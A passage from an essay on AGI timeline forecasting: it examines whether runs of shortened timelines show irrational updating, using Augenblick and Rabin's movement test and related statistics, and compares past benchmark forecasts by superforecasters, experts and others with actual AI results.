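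Greenblatt called his estimates "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning they tend to change when he thinks about them more. A comment under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, apparently also his, gives an example. He first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then looked at his numbers again and decided he was closer to Lifland. He said this was mostly because thinking more carefully had made his timelines slightly longer.

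Other forecasters changed direction at about the same times. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how short timelines became popular after the first reasoning models, scepticism followed in 2025, and forecasts shifted back towards early dates in 2026.

After METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, many people shortened their timelines again, including the AI Futures Project. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who made a major update had been mistaken before. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of the updates felt like "people fixing their failure to update previously".

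He is right about people who thought the report would probably confirm the companies' claims. Someone who was 75% sure that it would, and gave AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, could raise that chance to at most 40% when it did. But companies have reasons to exaggerate, and a forecaster who distrusted them, reasonably or not, could learn a lot when outsiders with access reached a similar conclusion.

### Forecasters who kept longer timelines

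The forecasting firm FutureSearch worked on the timelines forecast for *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and Lifland, but says it predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other forecasters thought (FutureSearch, 2025). Six months later, it cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In an October 2025 interview, Karpathy had answered "Actually making it work" when asked what was holding back coding agents, and had defended much longer timelines.

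In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen explains why years of impressive models haven't made him confident that AGI is less than ten years away. He thinks a very strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas and that people have found few of them. Language models still do badly on truly novel tasks and need far more data than people do. He doesn't consider their success on familiar tasks strong evidence that they have what AGI needs, and he says people who expect AGI soon haven't justified the assumption that progress will extend to creative work.

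Suppose two forecasters both give AGI by 2035 a 20% chance before seeing a very capable language model. The first thinks such a model is 80% likely if AGI is coming by then and 20% likely if it isn't, so seeing the model raises their estimate to 50%. The second agrees about the 80% but thinks the model is 70% likely even if AGI isn't coming by then, so their estimate rises only to about 22%. Both updates are consistent with conservation of expected evidence, but the forecasters disagree about how strongly the model points to AGI by 2035. Benson-Tilsen's view is closer to the second forecaster's.

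Abram Demski, who wrote *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, took the other side. He argued that AI companies had already changed their methods twice when they needed to, first by training models on human feedback and then by training them to reason through problems with checkable answers. The second change, which came with OpenAI's o1, had made him less worried that the companies would get stuck on one approach. He also thought AI could speed up its own development before it matched people at everything, and that researchers could keep trying after each failure.

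Demski admitted that his timeline had depended heavily on whom he had talked to last. His median for superintelligence was decades away after he talked with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after he talked with Kokotajlo. Someone who knows what both friends will argue should hold a view somewhere in between before talking to either.

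## Can a run of shortened timelines show that forecasters were irrational?

A critic can sometimes show from a forecaster's published numbers that the forecaster is irrational, without knowing what evidence they saw. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) does this by comparing how much a person changes their mind with how much more certain they become. A rational person changes their mind because they have learned something, so on average, large changes of mind should come with large gains in certainty. The test is good at catching swings like Demski's, whose view depended on which friend he had talked to last. It is much worse at catching a steady slide towards earlier dates, which is what critics of AGI forecasters usually complain about.

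### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence. A rise from 40% to 46%, for example, adds 0.06², or 0.0036. They define the uncertainty of a credence p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. A coherent forecaster's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in their uncertainty.

In their example, a person watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the probability that both land heads. The estimate starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss lands tails, the estimate drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so the movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty. No uncertainty remains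 after the second toss.

The proof is short. If a credence moves from p to q, its movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The forecaster knows p before the update, so 2p − 1 is a fixed number. Under conservation of expected evidence, q equals p on average, so p − q averages zero, and so does the whole expression. This holds at every step, so it also holds for the sum of any number of steps. The difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty is called excess movement. If excess movement averages well above zero over many forecasts, the forecaster is changing their mind too much for what they are learning.

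Foster and Stine derive the same result for threshold forecasts such as "AGI by 2035". They also show that a forecaster's movement so far plus their remaining uncertainty is a martingale.

### A steady climb from 10%

Suppose a forecaster raises their credence in AGI by 2035 from 10% in steps of ten points.

| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement | Total excess so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
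| 10% to 20% | 0.01 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 20% to 30% | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 30% to 40% | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 40% to 50% | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 60% to 70% | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| 70% to 80% | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| 80% to 90% | 0.01 | 0.07 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| 90% to 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.08 | 0 |

When the forecaster reaches 60%, their movement is 0.05 and their uncertainty has risen by 0.15, so the excess is 0.20. If the forecaster continues to 100%, the excess falls back to zero, even though all nine changes were in the same direction.

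This happens because excess movement is positive when a credence moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away. The test therefore measures a tendency to return to 50%. In a long climb that passes through 50%, the positive excess movement below 50% can cancel the negative excess movement above it. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at finding drift towards one particular answer. Their test also ignores any change that starts at exactly 50%. Someone who went from 50% to 75% on a thousand questions would pass, although they should have started at 75%.

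An excess of 0.20 isn't very surprising either. A coherent forecaster who starts at 10% has an uncertainty of 0.09, so the sum of their movement and remaining uncertainty should still average 0.09 later on. At 60%, the movement is 0.05 and the remaining uncertainty is 0.24, which add up to 0.29. Because the sum can't be negative, it can be 0.29 or higher at most 31% of the time (0.09/0.29). Under the simpler bound on how far a credence can move, a forecaster at 10% has at most a one-in-six chance of ever reaching 60%. That limit is stricter, so the more elaborate test adds nothing in this case.

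The result also depends on the deadline. Suppose two updates raise a forecaster's credence in AGI by 2030 from 10% to 20% to 30%, and their credence in AGI by 2050 from 60% to 70% to 80%. The 2030 credences have an excess of 0.14, which looks like too much movement, while the 2050 credences have an excess of −0.06, which looks like too little. Augenblick and Rabin have a version for many outcomes that adds up movement and uncertainty across all of them. For AGI, the outcomes could be arrival in each year, plus never. This avoids having to choose a deadline, but it requires the forecaster's whole distribution at every update, and most individual AGI forecasters have published little more than a median.

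A few forecasters have given probabilities for a fixed deadline. Cotra's rise from 15% to 35% for transformative AI by 2036 has an excess of 0.14. Greenblatt's rise from about 15% to a bit below 30% for fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 has an excess of about 0.10, and Kokotajlo's rise from 30% to 40% for human-level AI by 2040 has an excess of 0.04. All three are positive, but any rise that starts below 50% has a positive excess.

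Three changes are also far too few. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only on data with a total movement of at least 3, and these three changes add up to about 0.07. Reaching 3 would take 300 changes of ten points each. For a single question that starts at 50%, they prove that a coherent person's movement has at most a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07, and they believe the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. Reaching even 1.31 would take 131 changes of ten points each.

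### Records that the test can't judge

Very small changes on a single question can't count as evidence that a forecaster is irrational. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and who is equally likely to make one on any day. Suppose he has a 50% chance of getting through a 100-day campaign without one. If he does, an observer's credence that he will win rises from 50% to 100% in 100 small steps, and the total movement (the sum of the squared changes) is only about 0.003. The expected movement is 0.25, and nearly all of it comes from the campaigns in which a gaffe sends the credence to zero. Half of all coherent observers would therefore report only small rises. A forecaster who expects AGI unless progress stalls is in much the same position.

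Mean dates are even harder to judge. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values is very likely for some coherent forecaster. For example, a forecaster can be 99% sure that their mean date for AGI will be two years earlier next year, as long as they see a 1% chance that it will be 198 years later. Credences can't change like this, because they can't go above 100% or below zero.

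A critic who knows the initial variance of the forecaster's timeline can also judge the size of the changes, because the squared changes in the mean date should add up to that variance on average by the time AGI arrives. If the standard deviation is 10 years, the variance is 100, so one change of 10 years or four changes of 5 years would be unremarkable. But this applies only to means, and most published AGI dates are medians.

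A forecaster can also pass the test while ignoring evidence. Someone who doesn't read about AI for two years and then catches up all at once has the same record as a coherent person who received no news for two years. Reporting a credence only occasionally doesn't affect the test, unless the forecaster chooses when to report based on what they have learned. In that case, the equality is guaranteed only over the whole life of a question, including its outcome. AGI forecasters often publish because they have just changed their minds, and the outcome is still unknown.

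### What tests of real forecasters have found

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, so the excess movement seems to reflect a stable habit. Careless reporting is unlikely to explain the excess, because forecasters who believed an event had a 50% chance would have had to report numbers scattered between roughly 25% and 75%.

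Sluggish updating would usually produce the opposite, too little movement. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, the beliefs of people who gave each piece of evidence about three quarters of its proper weight moved 27% too little. The geopolitical forecasters seem to have overreacted to news or forgotten too much of what they knew. Foster and Stine also say that, in their experience, forecasts more often change too much than too little.

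People may overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people clues of 16 different strengths about which of two possibilities was true. They overreacted to clues that were right less than 60% of the time and underreacted to clues that were right at least two thirds of the time. Prices in sports betting and stock options followed a similar pattern, moving too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near. If AGI forecasters behave the same way, they overreact to an ordinary model launch and underreact to a decisive result. Only underreacting would leave them needing to revise their forecasts further in the same direction.

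A forecaster called SimonM tested more directly whether Metaculus forecasts were sluggish. He used about 1,000 yes-or-no questions to check whether a rise in the combined forecast on one day predicted another rise the next. In general, a rise predicted a fall. He thought this was because the forecasts were noisy, especially on questions with few forecasters, so a random bump tended to disappear the next day.

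The questions with the most forecasters seemed to have some momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 between one day's change and the next. A rise of five points would then predict a further rise of about half a point. SimonM estimated this correlation by eye. He said he had to torture the data to find it and wasn't convinced it was real. Even real momentum wouldn't show that individuals were sluggish, because a combined forecast can drift when some forecasters haven't updated yet.

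Small updates can be a sign of skill. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less skilled forecasters tended to resubmit their old forecasts or make rare, large revisions. Forecasters who made small updates were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better, while those who made frequent updates improved over time.

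A good AGI forecaster might therefore move their date a little every month rather than by ten years every other year. However, Atanasov and colleagues measured the size and frequency of updates, not whether one update predicted the direction of the next, so their result doesn't show that a forecaster is rational if all their small updates move the date earlier.

### One history and no outcome

The fact that many AGI forecasters shortened their timelines is weaker evidence of irrationality than it would be if they were forecasting unrelated questions, because they all see the same releases. A coherent forecaster who gives an event a 10% probability has at most a 20% chance of ever raising it to 50%. If ten forecasters started at 10% on ten unrelated questions, the chance that all of them would reach 50% would be at most about one in ten million, and a critic who saw this happen could safely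 conclude that most of them had started too low. But if ten AGI forecasters start with the same views and interpret the news in the same way, the chance that all ten go from 10% to 50% can still be 20%.

Real forecasters don't agree that closely, so ten of them provide somewhat more evidence than one, but nobody knows how much more. Using several AGI questions doesn't solve the problem either, because a single impressive model can bring forward the forecast dates for weakly general AI, general AI and automated coding all at once. Augenblick and Rabin assume that questions are independent when they calculate how much total movement to expect across many of them.

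A test for irrationality can also mislead if people choose the question after seeing how its forecasts moved. Even if all the forecasts are coherent, a person who follows 20 unrelated questions should expect about one to fail a test that coherent forecasts fail 5% of the time. AGI forecasters are accused of irrationality partly because their timelines have moved so much.

The best way to detect sluggish updating requires knowing how the forecasted questions turned out. In *Rational predictions often update predictably*, Lewis suggests comparing the calibration of people's first forecasts on each question with that of their later ones. If they start out well calibrated but respond too little to new evidence, their later forecasts will become increasingly underconfident. For example, events they later put at 80% might happen 90% of the time. Lewis says this test requires a significant track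 record across many questions, and he guesses that weaker forecasters more often have the opposite faults of overconfidence and overreaction to recent news.

Nobody can check the calibration of AGI forecasts yet, because no AGI question has resolved. Even when one does, it will supply a single outcome for everyone's forecasts. A calibration check can also miss a fault that the movement test would catch. Augenblick and Rabin describe a person who forgets all earlier evidence and forecasts only from the latest piece. That person can be perfectly calibrated, but their credence will keep jumping around without settling.

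### Rational people who started in the wrong place

Economists have a similar puzzle about professional forecasters, whose errors on interest rates and economic growth are often predictable from their earlier errors and revisions. Many economists have concluded that these forecasters use information badly. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) offers another explanation, that the forecasters don't know how the economy works and are learning about it rationally but very slowly.

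Researchers simulated forecasters who update by Bayes' rule and gave them real American data from the early post-war years onwards. In 1951, the simulated forecasters thought interest rates were unlikely to move far from their usual level for decades. That was reasonable, since America had spent most of its history on a gold or silver standard and rates had been fairly stable. Rates then rose for about thirty years and fell for about thirty more. The simulated forecasts failed the standard tests of rationality in the same ways as real forecasts, even though every update followed Bayes' rule.

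Farmer and colleagues also ran simulations in which they set how interest rates truly behaved. Forecasters who initially expected rates to return to normal too quickly seemed to underreact to news, while those who expected too slow a return seemed to overreact. When the initial beliefs were centred on the truth, the pattern disappeared. After 70 years of learning, the forecasters could still be very far from the truth. Forecasters of actual interest rates would have made errors about as large if they had started with no particular opinion.

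A forecaster who updates correctly can still take years to recognize fast AGI progress. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a fast world, in which 70% of major releases are strong, and an 80% chance to a slow world, in which 50% are. Each strong release multiplies their odds on the fast world by 1.4, and each weak one multiplies them by 0.6. If the world is fast, it will typically take about 34 releases, 24 of them strong, to raise their probability of the fast world to just over 80%. At four releases a year, that probability would mostly rise for more than eight years. Like Alice with her loaded die, the forecaster could not have predicted the trend.

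The economist Anna Cieslak, quoted in slides for a 2022 talk by Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, warns that errors can be predictable in hindsight without being obvious mistakes that people could easily have fixed at the time. The researcher who finds a pattern in the errors knows how the data turned out. Similarly, a critic in 2026 who says forecasters should have seen the trend in 2020 knows which of several possible trends continued.

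This defence has limits because, as Farmer and colleagues note, people learn quickly about things that follow a regular pattern. New benchmark results come out every few months, so forecasters should soon learn how fast scores are improving, and they have little excuse for being surprised by the same trend year after year. They can't learn as quickly how high the scores must be before a system counts as AGI, because they have never seen a system reach that point, so it is easier to defend them for changing their minds slowly about that.

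Readers of Andrew Gelman's statistics blog had a related argument about election forecasts in the comments on *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts and some other issues*. Some thought anyone could check whether FiveThirtyEight's published probabilities formed a martingale. Others objected that a list of numbers can be a martingale only relative to a particular model of the world.

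Another reader replied that the numbers can still discredit the model. A forecast that jumps from 1% to 99% and back every few days might be coherent given what the forecaster believes, but those beliefs are clearly a poor guide to elections. Gelman added that polls tend to drift back towards their average but the forecast shouldn't, since a good model already allows for that drift.

We can't tell from the published numbers alone whether forecasters were incoherent, started with a poor model, or saw an unlikely run of events. A critic who says a forecaster should have started with a shorter timeline may be right about the forecaster's model, but showing this requires an argument about AI.

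### How much a run should count

A run of changes in one direction is still some evidence of sluggishness, because sluggish forecasters produce such runs more often than coherent ones do. One commenter made this point in reply to Lewis, while accepting his argument about skew. The commenter guessed that the evidence favoured sluggishness by about 2 to 1 in the case of Metaculus, but said the number was made up.

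If a run of shortened timelines is twice as likely from a sluggish forecaster as from a coherent one, someone who thought there was a 30% chance that a forecaster was sluggish would go up to 46% after seeing the run. That ratio is plausible in simple cases. Suppose a coherent forecaster is equally likely to move earlier or later each time, while a sluggish one is equally likely to start in either direction but then repeats their last direction 63% of the time. The coherent forecaster has a 1 in 16 chance of moving earlier four times in a row, and the sluggish one has about a 1 in 8 chance.

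Skew makes the evidence weaker. The forecaster who expected AGI only if four releases kept pace had a 41% chance of four shortenings in a row without being sluggish. Even if a sluggish forecaster were certain to produce the same run, it would favour sluggishness by only 2.4 to 1. The ratios also can't be multiplied across forecasters watching the same releases. If ten forecasters each had a 2-to-1 run, the combined ratio would be 1,024 to 1 if their evidence were independent, but it would stay close to 2 to 1 if they all reacted alike to the same news.

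The commenter also thought that sluggish updating was common, partly because they found it hard to avoid themselves. The geopolitical tournament suggests that overreaction is at least as common among individuals, although its questions were much shorter-term than AGI. People may also be slower to change what they publish than what they believe. Christiano (2018), in *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating*, describes the same incentive to move gradually that Cotra later felt. Critics who treat every big revision as an admission of error strengthen that incentive, and so make published forecasts change more slowly than the forecasters' beliefs.

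## Have forecasters underestimated AI progress where the answer is known?

No AGI question has resolved, but forecasters have predicted how well AI systems would do on particular tests by particular dates, and many of those dates have passed. These forecasts are better evidence of bias than changes in predicted AGI dates, because anyone can compare them with what happened. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about half of the results should land above their median and about one in twenty above their 95th percentile, the score they thought AI had a 5% chance of beating. One result above the median means very little, but if results keep landing there, on questions that don't all depend on the same event, the forecaster is probably underestimating progress.

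How far a result lands above the median also matters. Someone who predicted a score of 60%, with a 90% interval from 45% to 75%, made an ordinary error if the score was 70%. If the score was 85%, they were either unlucky or much too confident.

### Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had created a test of competition mathematics called MATH, ran a forecasting contest on four benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems). He asked forecasters to predict the best score on each as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people competed on the forecasting platform Hypermind for $5,000 per benchmark.

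| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, above it |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above it |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters didn't expect AI to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress, but AI passed 50% in 2022, three years early. The forecasters did overestimate progress on the altered images.

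Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which accounts for some of the error. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that, without the limit, his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to predict the MATH score for 2026 using software with no such limit. AI's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

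The size of the MATH error depended heavily on the deadline, because a language model called Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question resolved. If its developers had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. When scores improve in jumps, a forecast for one date is a poor test, and a good forecaster needs a wide distribution. One reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

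The next year's results were more mixed. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had made his own forecasts in July 2022, and these results fell at his 41st and 66th percentiles, so he had expected slightly too much progress on MATH and too little on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. The MATH score was within the range Hypermind's forecasters gave, but the MMLU score was again far above their range.

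In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields made predictions and tried to persuade each other. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

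| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the figures for the three scores are the chances that AI would do at least that well, AI beat both groups' median forecasts on all four outcomes. The experts' errors were moderate, and all four outcomes fell within their 90% intervals, which leave 5% at each end. For the superforecasters, two of the scores were close to the top of the 90% interval, and the Olympiad result came before the interval began.

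These four errors aren't independent, since much the same advances in language models lay behind all of them. If the outcomes were unrelated, a single forecaster with the superforecasters' probabilities would give all four together a chance of about 3 in 100,000. If they were related, that chance could be much higher, but no higher than 2.3%, the probability of the least likely outcome. For the experts, the same limit is 8.6%. So the superforecasters' record is fairly strong evidence that they expected too little progress, while the experts may just have been somewhat unlucky.

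The superforecasters may have lacked information rather than responded slowly to it. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%. Steinhardt attributed this to their failure to predict Minerva and suggested the experts might have done better simply because they had heard about it in time.

Participants in the tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also predicted that machines would capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. So a general tendency to expect too little of new technology doesn't explain why these people underestimated AI.

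### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters forecast the best score that AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed, so the question will resolve at 33% or higher. The median expert had expected that score about five years later.

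However, a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best models before it had solved one each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than they had together. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and a lucky score is more likely than that because the question counts the best result from any model. The experts probably did expect too little, but the jump from 14% to 33% overstates their error.

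In April and May 2026, the panel predicted METR's time horizon at 80% reliability. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

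That was already above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months left. Unless METR revises its measurements downwards, the record can only rise. Horizons would have to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 at the end of December. That spring, Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of four months, which would give about 6.4 hours.

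The experts' longer-term answer is harder to defend. They gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would be able to do eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Their medians therefore imply that the horizon would grow 2.3-fold in about eight months, to 3.4 hours, and then take at least another three years to grow 2.4-fold. Group medians for separate questions needn't be consistent with each other, and some experts may have expected progress to stall. But a forecaster who personally held both views without a reason to expect a slowdown could foresee having to move the eight-hour date earlier.

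Cotra's software engineering predictions for 2026 soon looked too conservative. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that she decided this prediction had failed too after AI systems proved dozens of obscure theorems. When she checked, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

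### Forecasts that were too fast

The scenario *AI 2027* described AI progress in enough detail for its authors to grade it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that the quantities predicted in the scenario were advancing at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 the group put the figure at about 75%. A development predicted for two years after publication would take a little over three years at 65% of the predicted pace, and two years and eight months at 75%. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 were on pace.

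*AI 2027* is a scenario, though, not a median forecast. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and thought a specific hypothesis could be valuable even if it was unlikely. The scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, his median was a year later and Lifland's was 2031. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace therefore shows that *AI 2027* was too fast, but not that Lifland's own forecast was.

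The scenario scored especially low on uplift (how much AI speeds up the work of AI developers), at 17%. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this was mostly because the group had changed its mind about the level of uplift, not about how fast it was growing. The group wrote the scenario before METR published its finding that AI tools could slow programmers down, so its figure for early 2025 was too high. By late 2025, the group thought uplift had only just reached that starting figure. The AI Futures Project said this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh. The grade is too harsh if it is meant to measure the speed of progress, but overestimating what AI could already do is also a forecasting error. AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario.

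By November 2026 the group thought uplift was ahead of the scenario as well. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was making progress there about 1.7 times as fast. In *AI 2027*, uplift doesn't reach that level until five months later, and they call this very unexpected. The group had been too optimistic about uplift in 2025, but now believed it had been too pessimistic. However, METR said it wouldn't be surprised if progress was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The estimate is uncertain and covers only one company, so it is a much weaker test of a forecast than a published exam score.

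Some individuals predicted much faster progress than occurred. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, and rates it mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, during 2025, but none did. Victor Taelin defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could, and offered to bet up to $100,000 that it would exist by the end of 2025, but it did not.

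Large groups of forecasters have sometimes shown no clear bias. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy pooled all the questions in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found no evidence that the crowd expected too much or too little progress. The results seemed to be spread evenly over the crowd's percentiles, as they would be if its forecasts were well calibrated. But *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, another copy of the analysis, adds that when the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic. More than half of the results below its median also fell below its 10th percentile, compared with the one in five expected from a well-calibrated crowd. The crowd probably gave too little weight to very slow progress.

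Forecasters in the AI Digest's 2025 survey also did fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the median forecasts were close on four benchmarks, covering AI research tasks, hard mathematics, computer use and fixing software bugs. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they were about 20 points too low. One participant predicted that AI companies' annualized revenue would grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, and it reached about $30.5 billion, although they suspected that the starting figure was too low.

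People who expected AGI soon made good short-term forecasts in that survey, though the evidence comes from only three volunteers at one organisation. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They beat most other participants on Cybench, but each expected too much progress on at least one benchmark.

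### Who expected too little?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. When company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Todd said he had underestimated progress too. In March 2025 he projected what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued, and AI got there sooner.

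His ranking fits the tournament, where superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred and experts assigned 24.6%. It fits the expert panel less well. In 2026 the superforecasters' median forecast for METR's time horizon was slightly higher than the experts', and they expected eight-hour tasks two years sooner. The superforecasters may have learned from their earlier errors, or the panel may consist of different people.

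The case for bias is therefore strongest for the forecasts that superforecasters and Hypermind's forecasters made in 2021 and 2022 about tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Some of those results fell outside their 90% intervals. Experts have mostly underestimated progress too, but in the tournament the results were only above their medians. Not all AI forecasters have underestimated progress. The Metaculus crowd was about right on average, and *AI 2027* overestimated progress on most of the measures that could be checked.

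### Why the same bias need not affect AGI dates

A person can underestimate benchmark scores and still have a reasonable AGI date. A forecaster might think AGI needs both the skills that benchmarks test, which they expect by 2032, and the ability to learn a job over months, which they expect by 2040. If AI masters the benchmarks in 2026, their forecast for those skills was six years too late, but their AGI date should stay at 2040 unless the early success also suggests that AI will learn on the job sooner.

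The same forecasting error can also justify a large update to AGI timelines or none. Suppose a forecaster gave AGI by 2035 a 20% chance and, like the superforecasters, gave Olympiad gold by 2025 about 2.3%. If they thought gold was 5% likely in worlds where AGI comes by 2035 and 1.6% likely in the others, the result should have raised their probability of AGI by 2035 to about 44%. If they thought gold was 2.3% likely in both cases, they should have stayed at 20%.

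Naam also sees the gap between benchmarks and real work in data from inside Google. If he is right about it, someone whose benchmark forecasts were too low could still have been about right on how useful AI would be. But AI companies' revenue also grew faster than many people expected, and customers don't pay for benchmark scores, so usefulness must have grown quickly too, at least in some kinds of work.

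Forecasters don't always base their AGI dates on their narrower predictions. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that Cotra's model of transformative AI, given the tournament's forecasts of computing prices and spending, produces earlier dates than the superforecasters gave. Computing prices were already outside the participants' 90% interval, but correcting that forecast wouldn't necessarily change the dates of people who had never relied on the model.

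The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100, from AI or anything else, so we also can't find the right long-term view by asking whoever has the best short-term record. That comparison was about risks, not AGI dates, and many of the resolved questions had nothing to do with AI. A more direct test will come in 2030, when the tournament scores a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

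## When should you adopt now the belief you expect to hold later?

A forecaster who has often underestimated AI may suspect that a year from now they will expect AGI sooner than they do today. Whether they should change their forecast now depends on why they expect to change it later. They might learn something about AI, or they might just spend the year among people who are excited about it.

Conservation of expected evidence doesn't settle this, because it covers only the credences a person would reach by Bayes' rule. The Reflection principle, which van Fraassen proposed in 1984, covers the credences a person will actually hold. If Cr₀ is your credence now and Cr₁ is your credence at some later time, the principle is

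Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

If you learned today that you will later give AGI by 2035 a 60% chance, and nothing else, you should give it a 60% chance today. If you don't know what credence you will hold later, your credence today should be the average of the credences you might hold, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one.

### Later selves who deserve no trust

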